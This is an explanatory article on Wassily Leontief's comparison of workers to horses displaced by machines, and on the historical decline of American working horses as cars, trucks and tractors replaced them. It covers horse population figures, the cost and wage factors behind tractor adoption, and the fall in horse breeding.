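# Wassily Leontief's horse analogy and the decline of working horses

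## What Leontief said about horses and workers

Wassily Leontief compared human workers to the horses and mules that once pulled loads and farm implements in the United States. For decades, the number of American horses grew along with the economy, through successive waves of new machinery. Then, in the first half of the twentieth century, cars, trucks and tractors replaced most working horses. Leontief argued that something similar could happen to people who live by selling their labor, and that markets alone would not prevent it.

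Leontief (1905–1999) was an economist who developed input-output analysis, which uses a table of what each industry buys from every other. Economists can use it to estimate, for example, how much extra leather, labor and machinery a 10 percent rise in shoe production would take (the example is from the reference site Econlib). He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973 for this method.

Leontief's subject was technological unemployment, the loss of work caused by labor-saving machines. Whether a machine has that effect depends on whether it is a substitute for workers or a complement to them. A substitute can do another input's job, so improving it lowers demand for that input. A complement makes another input more useful, so improving it raises demand for that input. The same machine can be both, as the railway was for horses. It replaced long-distance coach horses, cutting the number of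 daily horse coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833, according to *learning more from horse employment history*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. But it also created work for local cart horses, which hauled goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses at work in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

### The fable of 1966

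Leontief first made the comparison in 1966, when he told the story of the horses at length in an essay for The New York Review of Books of December 15. The LessWrong post also dates it to 1966, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, place it in 1983.

The essay reviewed a report by a federal commission on automation that Congress had created in 1964. The commission's members held that if the government kept total spending high enough, displaced workers would find new jobs, except those who could not or would not move to expanding industries. By the time they reported, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent, and the Johnson administration largely ignored their recommendations, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technology and Employment* (1987). Leontief complained that they had not first asked whether machines can permanently lower the demand for labor.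 The English economist David Ricardo had concluded in 1821 that they could, and Leontief used horses to illustrate the reasoning.

Horses' position looked secure up to 1910, when by Leontief's figures the country had twenty million of them. The output of oats per horse rose from year to year, which Leontief treated as a rising standard of living. The average working year of a farm animal fell from 1,846 hours in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920. An economist would cite higher pay and shorter hours as good news for human workers. Leontief then imagined a "National (Horse) Commission" meeting in 1907, which he placed before the appearance of tractors, although a few gasoline tractors were already at work in that decade. Its staff would have extended the trends forward and calculated how much extra demand would keep a growing number of horses busy. Ten years later, if horses had had the vote, the government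 would probably have cut taxes and spent more. This would not have helped the horses, because the extra hauling and plowing would have been done by engines.

The fable works as a warning against extrapolation, since a long record of rising employment and living standards does not guarantee that either will continue. But it is not evidence that workers in 1966 were in the same position as horses in 1907, and Leontief offered none in the essay.

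Leontief named two ways people could avoid the horses' fate. He wrote that what happened to horses could conceivably happen to people but "under no circumstances would be allowed" to, because people have political power. He also pointed out that any horses that owned stocks or real estate would have prospered long after losing their jobs. For Leontief, then, the problem was how a country divides its income between hired workers and the owners of machines, land and other capital, and more total spending would not solve it.

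### The articles of 1979 and 1982

Leontief repeated the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), a short article for the magazine *Challenge* based on testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. He wrote that so few people had noticed technological unemployment because workers had taken it in the form of leisure. The average work week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, which he called "voluntary" technological unemployment. The week then stopped shrinking (it was still 41.8 hours in 1977) while machines kept improving, so he expected the next round of displacement to be involuntary.

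Leontief's evidence was mostly anecdotal. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift. Leontief conceded that new investment could create jobs, but at a rising cost of perhaps $10,000 per job in the late 1950s, $20,000 in 1979 and $50,000 or more twenty years later. The smelter is evidence of displacement in one plant, but it doesn't show how many jobs appeared elsewhere, which is the point in dispute.

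Leontief also stated the main weakness of his analogy in this article. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote; they can reason, and in a democracy they can vote. He had just argued that market forces would no longer shorten the working week on their own. So the difference he had in mind was political. People could choose an outcome that the market would not produce, but he did not claim that demand for their labor would continue. Later critics, such as Albrecht in *You are not a horse*, dispute the economics too.

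Leontief's next major statement, *The Distribution of Work and Income*, appeared in Scientific American in September 1982, as US unemployment passed 10 percent. He argued that earlier machines had displaced muscle, and that solid-state electronics was now taking over functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories. He compared technological progress to a slow return to Paradise, where Adam and Eve had lived well without working. If people suddenly arrived there, no one would have a job or a wage, and everyone would starve amid plenty without some new way of distributing income.

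Leontief's example of a successful transition was an Iowa farm. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses and perhaps a tractor, and most of its income was in effect wages. By 1982 machines did much of the work, the hours were shorter, and income from the family's capital more than made up for the lost wages. The change was nearly painless because the same family earned both kinds of income. The economics blog Conversable Economist, which quotes the passage, points out that it omits the fall in agriculture's share of American workers, from 25 to 30 percent around 1932 to 2 or 3 percent by 1982. Most of that family's neighbors had therefore left farming. This is a serious omission. The farm family resembles the horses that owned stocks, and most workers own no comparable share of the machines that might replace them.

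### The address of 1983

Leontief made the case most fully in a 1983 chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* identifies the text as the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium.

Leontief argued that the first industrial revolution had been good for workers because steam-driven machinery replaced physical effort but needed people to control and guide it. The machinery therefore complemented their mental abilities, and as demand for those abilities grew, competition among employers raised wages. Computers, he argued, were substitutes for mental work itself. A machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions, and the role of labor in production would then shrink as the horse's had. Consumers were spending more of their income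 on services, which created service jobs and hid this effect. But that shift had to slow once services made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, and automation was advancing in services too.

What he said about horses in the address comes down to four claims that one can check against the historical record.

Leontief held that tractors first reduced and then ended the horse's role in farming. If he was right about that order, the period when horses and tractors worked side by side was only a stage on the way to full replacement, though an observer at the time could easily have mistaken it for a stable division of labor.

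Leontief added that displaced horses had no other productive use. He used this to argue against the general proposition that a worker who loses a job in one industry will *necessarily* find one in another, perhaps after retraining. A single counterexample disproves a claim of necessity, so if horses found nothing, no economic law guarantees new work. This does not come close to showing that people will find nothing, since a person can learn many more tasks than a horse can. Leontief had also acknowledged in 1966 that race tracks employed more horses than ever, though far too few to make up for the loss.

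Cutting a horse's ration of oats, like cutting a worker's wages, could only delay replacement. On cost alone, a farmer keeps a horse as long as its feed and other upkeep, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, cost less than doing the same work by tractor. A smaller ration lowers the cost of feed, but only down to the least that a working horse can live on, while better tractors keep lowering the cost of tractor work. Once the tractor costs less than that minimum ration plus the other upkeep, no cut in oats can make the horse cheaper. Leontief thought there was even less room to cut human wages.

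The reasoning is valid if the machines improve far enough, and Leontief simply assumed that they would, "without any limits." He also considered only one way to make horses cheaper to keep, which was to cut their ration of oats. A fall in the price of oats would do the same without reducing a horse's feed, so the history of feed prices bears directly on how long horses could compete with machines.

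Finally, he claimed that the market had produced this outcome and that politics could have produced another. The price system, he said, "efficiently eliminated" horses from agriculture. If horses had been able to vote and join the Republican or Democratic Party, he said, things would have gone differently. Congress could have put twenty million unemployed horses out to pasture, perhaps by declaring them necessary for national defense and charging them to the military budget. Historians can check whether costs and prices drove the replacement, but no evidence can show what voting horses would have won, and Leontief presented that idea as a joke. The joke's serious point is that a country rich enough to replace its workers can also afford to support them.

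### Why output per horse rose as horses disappeared

In the 1966, 1979 and 1983 texts, Leontief warned that labor productivity, a standard statistic, can mislead. It is total output divided by the number of workers or by the hours they work. Here the same formula is applied, with invented numbers, to a farm that is replacing its horses with tractors while its harvest stays constant.

| Horses | Tractors | Harvest (tons) | Tons per horse | Tons per tractor |
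|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

By this measure, the last horse is a hundred times as productive as the horses in the first row, while the tractors become steadily less productive. The ratio for horses rises because the same harvest is divided among fewer animals, not because any horse pulls harder. Leontief's human example was a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators and a fixed number of calls. As automatic switchboards replace the operators, calls per operator rise, becoming infinite when no operators remain.

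The farmer instead compares the total cost of each way of doing the work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a day's plowing costs $4 with horses and $5 with a tractor, and that a better tractor lowers the tractor cost to $3. The farmer now sells horses, and output per remaining horse rises even though horses have become less worth keeping. Output per worker can likewise rise when employers want fewer workers. It can also rise when better tools make each worker more valuable, so the increase alone doesn't prove that employers want more workers or fewer.

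Leontief's arithmetic assumes constant output, so it is correct for a telephone exchange with a fixed number of calls, but cheaper calls can bring in more callers. The National Academy of Sciences review describes a study by the economists Denny and Fuss of telephone workers at Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972. Automation reduced the labor needed per unit of output, most of all in the least skilled occupations, but telephone traffic grew so much that employment in the four occupations they studied went up.

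### His remedies and the forecast of 1986

The historian of economics Hagemann recounts in *Leontief and his German period* that Leontief argued in the 1982 essay against both drastic general wage cuts and Luddite barriers to new technology. In the 1983 address, Leontief proposed spreading the remaining work more evenly through shorter hours, fewer workdays, longer vacations, earlier retirement and more years of schooling. He argued that raising hourly wages to make up for the lost hours would defeat the purpose, because employers would buy labor-saving machines sooner if labor became more expensive. He wanted employers to keep paying the market wage and the government to add income from outside the market, as it already did through Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare.

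Leontief had been thinking along these lines since 1966, when he discussed the negative income tax, a payment to families whose income falls below a set minimum. He believed that such payments could by themselves offset any loss in labor's share of national income. Conversable Economist also favors redistribution but distrusts another part of Leontief's program, the close cooperation of government, management and organized labor on the West German and Austrian model. It argues that established firms and their workers have reasons to resist the disruption from new technology. This objection has some force against Leontief because he too wanted policy to avoid obstructing technical progress "even indirectly."

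Leontief's detailed forecast was milder than his horse analogy. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin (1986) applied input-output analysis to the American economy up to 2000. Hagemann reports that their model covered 89 sectors and 53 occupations, and that it calculated investment internally, so it included the production of the new machines as well as their use. Counting the extra workers needed to build computer-based equipment, Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy could move smoothly from the old technologies to the new.

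The book and the address are compatible, since the address set no date and the book's forecast depended on a smooth transition, but they differ greatly in tone. In 1983 Leontief had written of the specter of technological unemployment that "this time it will not retreat." The milder forecast was more accurate on unemployment, as the US rate was at or below 5.5 percent for parts of the late 1980s, the 1990s and the mid-2000s. Looking back over those decades, Conversable Economist finds Leontief more accurate on the distribution of income, which had grown more unequal.

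## How many horses worked in the United States, and how cars and trucks replaced them off the farm

American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 21.5 million in 1900, according to the census table in the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) *Horses and Mules*. By 1920 they had 25.2 million, nearly six times the 1840 figure. Most historical totals combine horses and mules because they did much the same work. Including animals in towns and mines, the country had about 27 million horses, mules and donkeys in 1910, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925).

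Horse numbers grew faster than the human population, from one horse for every five Americans in 1860 to one for every three in 1910, according to a talk by the historian Ann Norton Greene, author of *Horses at Work*. Census figures show that by 1900 about 55 percent of farm horses and mules were west of the Mississippi, and that the western states and territories accounted for about two-thirds of the increase since 1840. New farms therefore explain a good deal of the growth. Greene argues that western settlement cannot explain it, because the vast majority of the animals lived east of the river, but the census figures contradict this.

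Greene's claim about machinery is better supported. From the 1830s on, farmers bought reapers, seed drills, hay rakes and threshers. These machines substituted for farm laborers but complemented horses, which had to pull or power them.

### Why canals and railways needed horses

A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart, according to *learning more from horse employment history*. Each ton of freight therefore needed far fewer horses. A canal could employ more horses than the road it replaced only if traffic grew enormously, or if the boats brought enough new carting work to the wharves. Whether this happened along the canal routes themselves is hard to say, according to the post. But canals still needed horses. The Erie Canal, which ran 363 miles across New York State, depended entirely on thousands of horses and mules on its towpath.

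The evidence on railways is better. After 1830, the Liverpool and Manchester line replaced almost all of the coaches on its route. The Annual Register's *The benefits of railways* (1832) says those coaches could carry 688 people a day when full. The railway carried 700,000 people in its first eighteen months, well over a thousand a day. An inside seat cost five shillings by rail and ten by coach. The website Songs from the Age of Steam, citing Christian Wolmar's history *Fire & Steam*, says half of the coaches stopped running within three months.

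Many more travelers were now arriving at each end of the line, and they relied on horses for the short, flexible trips that remained. Greene explains that locomotives could go only where there was track and were efficient only over long distances with few stops, because building up steam took time and fuel.

American railways needed even more of this work because rival companies kept separate depots and used different track gauges. In 1860 a traveler from Washington to New York had to change depots in Baltimore and Philadelphia. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, the city at first banned steam engines from its center for fear of fire and explosions, so horses pulled the railway cars into the downtown depots. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) notes that railway companies often owned the largest stables in a city. Morris also reports that the number of teamsters,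 or wagon drivers, rose by 328 percent in ten large American cities between 1870 and 1900, while population rose by 105 percent.

Greene reports that horse and mule numbers rose by 67 percent in the 1850s, as the railway network grew from 9,000 to 30,000 miles. This probably overstates the growth, since the census counted horses off farms in 1860 but not in 1850. On farms alone, the increase was 51 percent. The number of horses off farms is a better test of whether railways simply replaced horses, since those are the horses railways would have made redundant. That number rose from 1.2 million in 1860 to 2.9 million in 1900 and 3.2 million in 1910, according to the census.

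### When the number peaked, and how fast it fell

Sources put the peak anywhere from 1910 to 1925, mostly because they count different animals. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give a maximum of 26.7 million horses and mules on farms in 1918, including foals. Workstock, the USDA's term for farm animals old enough to work (aged three and over), peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, as foals born up to 1920 reached working age.

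Counts that leave out mules show a different trend. The census counted 19.8 million horses on farms in both 1910 and 1920, while the number of mules on farms rose from 4.2 million to 5.4 million, so the whole increase was in mules. Mules peaked in 1925, at 5.9 million, according to the blog post *1938 horses and mules* (2013). A census held every ten years also cannot show a peak in 1918.

National totals are the least reliable, because counts of horses off farms were rare. In the mid-1910s, a newspaper item called *Our Friend Horse* gave a total of 28.9 million horses and mules. It added the 1910 count of city horses to then-current farm figures, although many of those city horses were gone by then.

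The figures below for the decline on farms come from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a USDA report. They differ slightly from the census figures because USDA made its own yearly estimates.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Fall since the previous row | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.7 million | – | – |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 26% | 2.9% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 24% | 2.7% |
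| 1950 | 7.8 million | 46% | 6.0% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 57% | 10.0% |

The percentage decline accelerated only after 1940. The number of animals lost each year changed much less. Farms lost about 660,000 a year in the 1920s, 460,000 in the 1930s, 670,000 in the 1940s and 550,000 between 1950 and 1958. Much of the acceleration therefore came from losing a similar number of animals each year from a shrinking herd.

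By the end, the count also overstated how much work horses were doing. Csorba describes a 1956 survey in which about 85 percent of the remaining animals did at least one day of farm work that year, but two-thirds of the farms that used them did so on fewer than ten days.

### The jobs horses lost in towns and cities

The number of horses fell earlier and much faster off the farm than on it. Olmstead and Rhode cite figures of 3.45 million nonfarm horses in 1910 (including about 270,000 mules), 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The nonfarm number fell 38 percent between 1910 and 1920, while the number on farms rose until 1918, and then fell 82 percent in the next five years.

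The 1925 figure is an estimate. A contemporary article in Time gave the "usual number" of horses in cities as 1.8 million, nearly five times as many, but that wording suggests it was repeating an older count. Feed statistics also fit a collapse in numbers. Olmstead and Rhode report that the cropland needed to feed animals off farms shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930.

Cars and trucks began replacing horses before the farm totals showed it. In the early 1910s, a newspaper item headed *More Horses* expressed surprise that the country had 3.4 percent more horses and mules than at the 1910 census, despite the pleasure car and the commercial truck. The percentage matches USDA's farm series, which left out the off-farm horses that motor vehicles were replacing first.

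Manhattan had 130,000 horses in 1900 and Chicago 74,000, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*. But most horses off farms lived in smaller places. The 1900 census found about 4,400 horses per 100,000 people in cities of more than 25,000 (Roberts, *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*). About 20 million Americans lived in such cities, which implies that fewer than 900,000 of the 2.9 million horses off farms were there.

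A flu epidemic among horses in 1872 had shown how much cities depended on them. In Philadelphia the streetcars stopped, building sites closed, and freight piled up at the wharves and depots. In Boston a fire destroyed 776 buildings, partly because too few horses were well enough to pull the fire engines.

Public transport was the first large job that horses lost. From the 1820s they had pulled omnibuses, large coaches on fixed routes, each using about eleven horses a day. Companies then put the vehicles on rails, which doubled the load a horse could pull and raised speeds by half. Fares fell and ridership rose sharply, so companies used more horses even though each horse could do more work. By 1881 American street railways had 100,000 horses and carried 1.2 billion passengers a year, according to Miami University's *Horsecars* (2013).

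In the 1890s, electric streetcars replaced the horses that pulled street railway cars. But the number of city horses kept growing, because street railways had used only a small share of them and demand for hauling was rising. In Bunk's *Did Cars Rescue Our Cities From Horses?*, the historian Martin Melosi objects to the idea of a clean break between the horse and car eras. His objection is right for passenger travel, since the electric streetcar came between the two.

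Cars then replaced horse-drawn carriages and cabs. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counts in New York first showed more cars than horses, according to Morris. *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* records 19.95 million registered motor vehicles in the country by 1925. Towns had never had nearly that many horses, and few city dwellers had owned one. Most cars therefore created new travel or replaced walking and streetcar rides, rather than taking the place of a particular horse.

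Freight was the last big job horses lost off the farm. Morris dates the truck's final replacement of the horse cart to the 1920s, which fits the collapse in horse numbers between 1920 and 1925. Greene notes that horses still delivered milk and ice for decades afterward because those rounds involved constant stopping and starting.

### What made motor vehicles cheaper or better

Observers at the time calculated that a car cost less to own and run than a horse-drawn vehicle, according to Morris, who gives no figures. A city horse ate roughly 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year and needed a stall on expensive urban land. Keeping horses cost so much that streetcar companies found it cheaper to work a few to death than to keep more and treat them well. The average streetcar horse lasted barely two years.

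Each horse produced between fifteen and thirty pounds of manure a day. Early in the nineteenth century, stable owners sold it to farmers as fertilizer, but by the end of the century the number of horses had grown so much that stable owners had to pay to have the manure carted away.

Motor vehicles were also faster and took up less of the street than a wagon and team. Cities were laying smooth asphalt, which suited rubber tires but was slippery under iron horseshoes, especially when wet. Horses fell about once every hundred miles on average, and a badly injured animal could block the street until someone removed it. Road improvements no longer favored horses as they had in the days of turnpikes and stagecoaches.

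Greene thinks that cost and performance do not fully explain the change. Middle-class reformers blamed horses for dirt, danger and disorder, and they saw the car as a way to avoid monopolistic streetcar companies and immigrant passengers. Greene concludes that horse power declined "because people came to believe that horses were somehow holding America back." This may well explain some of the enthusiasm for private cars, but it explains less about trucks. A coal merchant had to pay for either a truck or a team, and many merchants kept their teams until the 1920s, long after reformers began saying that the horse must go.

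### Horses since 1960

*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby 2007) places the low point of the American horse population in the 1950s and gives a total of 3.1 million horses and mules for 1960. Numbers recovered after the low point as people began to keep horses for pleasure. USDA's broadest survey found 5.3 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys at the start of 1999, about a fifth of the 1910 total. Olmstead and Rhode note that almost all of these animals were for recreation.

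Modern counts disagree even more than the old ones. The American Horse Council, a lobbying organization, estimated 9.2 million horses for 2003. The American Veterinary Medical Association estimated 5.1 million for 2001 from a household survey. USDA's 2002 farm census counted only 3.75 million animals, because it covers places that produce at least $1,000 worth of farm goods a year and misses many horses in suburban paddocks. Kilby considers the Horse Council's number the most complete, although the council benefits from a large one. Stable Management reports that USDA counted 3.6 million horses and ponies on farms in 2002, 4.0 million in 2007 and 3.6 million in 2012.

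This recovery did not give displaced horses new work. A horse replaced by a truck in 1922 was dead long before 1960, and the later animals were bred for different buyers. The rise in numbers therefore does not contradict Leontief's claim that displaced horses had no other productive use. A few horses still work. Amish farmers plow with them, ranchers herd cattle on them, and some police forces patrol on horseback. Greene says some loggers and winegrowers have gone back to horses because they are more precise than machines.

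## How tractors replaced horses on farms

Horses lasted longer on farms than in towns mainly because a farm team did many jobs, and early tractors could do only a few of them. A farmer who bought a tractor for plowing still needed horses for cultivating and hauling. Between about 1910 and 1940, engineers redesigned the tractor until it could do almost all of this work.

### The jobs tractors took over

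Tractors took over plowing first. Plowing required more power than any other job, about 60 percent of the year's total on a wheat farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for the plowing season. The first gasoline tractors, which went on sale in 1902, weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They could plow, harrow and drive a threshing machine by a belt, but they could not work among growing crops, so at best they replaced the extra plow horses.

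The Fordson, a small tractor that Henry Ford introduced in 1917, was the first to be mass-produced. In 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. But it sat too low to pass over young corn or cotton, so farmers could not use it to cultivate (work the soil between the rows to kill weeds). Some crops needed cultivating as many as six times a season. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 calculation that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for small grains such as wheat, but only 38 percent for row crops. Five or six horses could run a whole corn farm, and the jobs the tractor could not do still took four to six, so buying a tractor saved a corn farmer hardly any horses.

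International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor. The company built about 200 prototypes in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground and its wheels could straddle the rows, so it could take over cultivating. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that carried engine power to the towed machine. Earlier towed machines had drawn their power from a wheel turning on the ground, so either horses or a tractor could pull them. The shaft gave tractors an advantage over horses in pulling harvesting equipment.

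Hauling was one of the last big jobs horses still did on farms. Tractors with steel wheels were slow and rough on the road. Rubber tires, which became available in 1932, let farmers use tractors to pull loads and travel between distant fields. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had rubber tires. In 1934 International Harvester began selling a smaller and cheaper general-purpose model for farms that had only one horse or mule. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that most farms no longer needed horses by the early 1940s.

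The order in which farmers bought tractors fits this history. Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties and found that tractors spread fastest in wheat-growing counties in the late 1920s. For each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, the share of farms with a tractor rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points between 1925 and 1930. The amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s, with general-purpose tractors on sale, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result holds after adjusting for factors including farm size, credit conditions and government relief. This is good evidence that what tractors could do, and not just what they cost, determined when they replaced horses.

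### Horses and tractors on the same farm

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 11 percent of the horsepower on American farms in 1920, 40 percent in 1930, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960. Yet in 1940 more than half of farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

| Share of farms with | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules only | 53.0% | 38.8% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
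| Both animals and tractors | 18.6% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Tractors only | 4.5% | 9.5% | 23.2% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

The two sets of figures are compatible because one tractor had the power of many horses, and larger farms were more likely to own one. Between 1920 and 1940, farms gained about 22 million horsepower in tractors but lost only about 7 million in animals, so the horsepower shares exaggerate how much work horses had lost by 1940. The shares measure the power available on farms, not the hours that each tractor or animal worked.

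In 1940, four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. The share of farms with both peaked in 1945, and by 1954 farms with only tractors were the largest group, so Leontief was right about the order of events.

Many farms with neither horses nor tractors probably hired a neighbor or a contractor with a tractor. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire, which helped owners of small farms pay for their machines.

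### How cheap horses and cheap feed delayed the change

Falling horse prices also prolonged the period when horses and tractors were both in use. Better tractors lowered the demand for horses, but the horses already alive could work for years, so their price had to fall until farmers were willing to keep them. Olmstead and Rhode find that the real price of a grown horse in 1925 was less than half what it had been in 1915. The real price of tractors fell steeply in the same period, and horse prices fell nearly as fast. Tractors cannot have caused the whole fall in horse prices, since only 7 percent of farms had one in 1925. Towns were also getting rid of their horses in those years.

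Each horse that a tractor replaced also made the remaining horses slightly cheaper to feed. A mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and once the horse was gone, the farmer could use that land to grow something to sell. Tractors also raised yields by helping farmers get their work done on time. The larger supply of crops lowered their prices, including the price of feed, which was the main expense of keeping a horse.

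Leontief's argument about oats did not account for this fall in feed prices, which could be large enough to make horses cheaper than tractors. In a chapter reprinted in Miller's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*, the historian George Ellenberg describes a study of 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois. In that study, tractors cost less to operate than horses in 1920, when feed was expensive, but more in 1921.

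Many later studies also found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was a temporary result of falling horse and feed prices, not a sign that horses could compete in the long run. Leontief's conclusion therefore still holds, although his reasoning was incomplete. Cheaper feed delayed the replacement of horses but did not prevent it. Feed prices could also fall only so far, because farmers could use the land for other crops or for cattle.

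The delay was longest in the South. In the East South Central states (Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi), only 1.3 percent of farms had tractors in 1925, but horse prices there had already fallen by half since 1920. Horses were sold in a national market, so when northern farms and cities needed fewer of them, they became cheaper in the South as well. Caterpillar dealers in California even took horses in trade and shipped them to southern buyers. Part of the fall must have come from the general crash in farm prices after the First World War, so it is hard to know how much of it tractors caused.

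Southern labor arrangements probably mattered more. Workers picked cotton by hand until after the Second World War, and in most of the South landowners secured pickers through year-long tenancy or sharecropping contracts. Because those workers were on the farm all year, landowners had less reason to buy a tractor for plowing. Gross points out that Texas and Oklahoma, where migrant workers picked much of the cotton, adopted tractors sooner. In 1940, 15 percent of farms in the region that includes those two states had tractors, compared with less than 4 percent in the East South Central states. Cheap horses alone can't easily explain that gap, because horse prices moved together across the country.

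### The case for wages and better tractors

In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) give falling horse prices almost no role. Their mathematical model assumes that farmers can rent tractors, horses, land and labor freely and always choose the most profitable combination. When they entered the actual prices and wages for 1910 to 1960, the number of tractors in the model closely followed the real number.

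They reran the model with one factor at a time held at its 1910 level to find out which changes mattered. Without the rise in wages, the model had about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Without improvements in tractor quality, which more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 on their index, the shortfall was severe. Keeping horse prices fixed made hardly any difference, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

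Wages mattered because horses needed so much human work. Someone had to drive the team, and someone had to feed and care for the animals even on days they didn't work. In 1944 American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules. Real farm wages changed little between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when farms lost almost half of their horses and mules. Leontief's argument about oats also left out this cost. Even if feed had become much cheaper, the labor needed to drive and care for horses was becoming more expensive.

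The horse industry tried to reduce this cost. The Horse Association of America, a lobbying group formed in late 1919, promoted the "big hitch," in which one person drove a large team pulling heavier equipment. An agricultural adviser in South Dakota reported that farmers with teams of eight to twelve horses were doing more work than two or three men had done before. The big hitch was little help in the South, where many farmers had a single mule. Ellenberg, in the chapter that Miller reprints, argues that the campaign also had a basic flaw, because its measure of horses was how many acres one person could cover in a day, and tractors kept improving on that measure.

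The two papers disagree less than they first appear to, because both give better tractors a large role. In Olmstead and Rhode's statistical analysis, the fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages accounts for about 22 percent of the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960, and larger farms account for about 8 percent. Most of the rest is a general change over time, which includes better tractors and farmers learning about them. Manuelli and Seshadri tested only part of the argument about prices when they held horse prices constant, because cheaper feed also mattered. Neither paper isolates the effect of feed prices.

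The model's horse numbers fall much more steeply after 1940 than the real ones did, so it leaves out something that kept horses on farms. It also uses a single national measure of tractor quality. Gross objects that this hides the most important difference, since a Fordson was useful on a wheat farm but could not replace the horses on a corn farm at any price.

### Why breeding collapsed before the herd did

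A breeder, unlike a farmer who already owns a grown horse, has to recover the cost of raising the animal. Low horse prices can therefore stop breeding while grown horses are still worth keeping. Olmstead and Rhode measure the breeder's incentive with a ratio they jokingly call Dobbin's q, after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another one:

Dobbin's q = price of a grown horse ÷ cost of raising one

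Breeding is profitable when q, the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising one, is above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $100 to raise a colt to working age and a grown horse sells for $125. Then q is 1.25, and the breeder earns $25. If the price of a grown horse falls to $60, q is 0.6 and the breeder loses $40. Cheaper feed might lower the cost of raising a colt to $80, but q would rise only to 0.75, so breeding would still lose money and someone who needed a horse would do better to buy a grown one.

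To estimate the real ratio, Olmstead and Rhode started with a 1912 government survey of what it cost to raise a horse to age three. They used the prices of feed, labor, land and credit to extend those costs to other years. They then compared changes in q from 1914 to 1960 with changes in the number of colts under one year old as a share of all horses and mules. A lasting 10 percent fall in q reduced this share by 6.8 to 9.2 percent over the same year and the next three, depending on how they estimated the cost of raising a colt. A herd that had been producing 10 colts per 100 animals would then produce between 9.1 and 9.3.

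A statistical relationship like this does not by itself prove that prices caused the change, but breeding was clearly a business decision. Only 1.5 percent of farms had a stallion in 1920, and farmers castrated most male horses. Breeders had also cut back when horse prices fell in the 1890s, long before tractors threatened to replace horses.

The number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) in six important states peaked around 1915, three years before the total number of horses and mules on farms did. By the mid-1920s, these states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks as a decade earlier. USDA reported in its 1931 yearbook that breeders were producing only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the herd.

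The number of workstock peaked in 1923, but by then breeding had already fallen below the replacement level. As fewer young animals replaced the old ones, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new horsepower farmers added each year, except in the worst part of the Depression. The number of horses at work was a poor guide to their future because it reflected decisions breeders had made years earlier.

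The decline was uneven. In the early 1930s, the few large companies that now dominated the tractor industry barely changed their prices while other prices fell, so tractors became more expensive in real terms. Farm wages also fell. Horse breeding recovered slightly in the middle of the decade, then declined again from the late 1930s.

### What happened to the animals and the land

Most of the horses and mules displaced before the 1940s probably stayed on farms until they died or became too old to work. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered 18,700 horses and mules, equal to 6 percent of the number Csorba counted as disappearing from farms that year. In 1956, they slaughtered 185,000, or 49 percent. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

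Csorba's number of animals "disappearing" is the fall in the total from one year to the next. It leaves out animals that died and were replaced by colts, so the share of departing horses that went to these plants was lower than these percentages. But the figures also leave out any slaughter in plants without federal inspection. Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept old horses out of affection even after buying a tractor, which must have slowed the decline in numbers.

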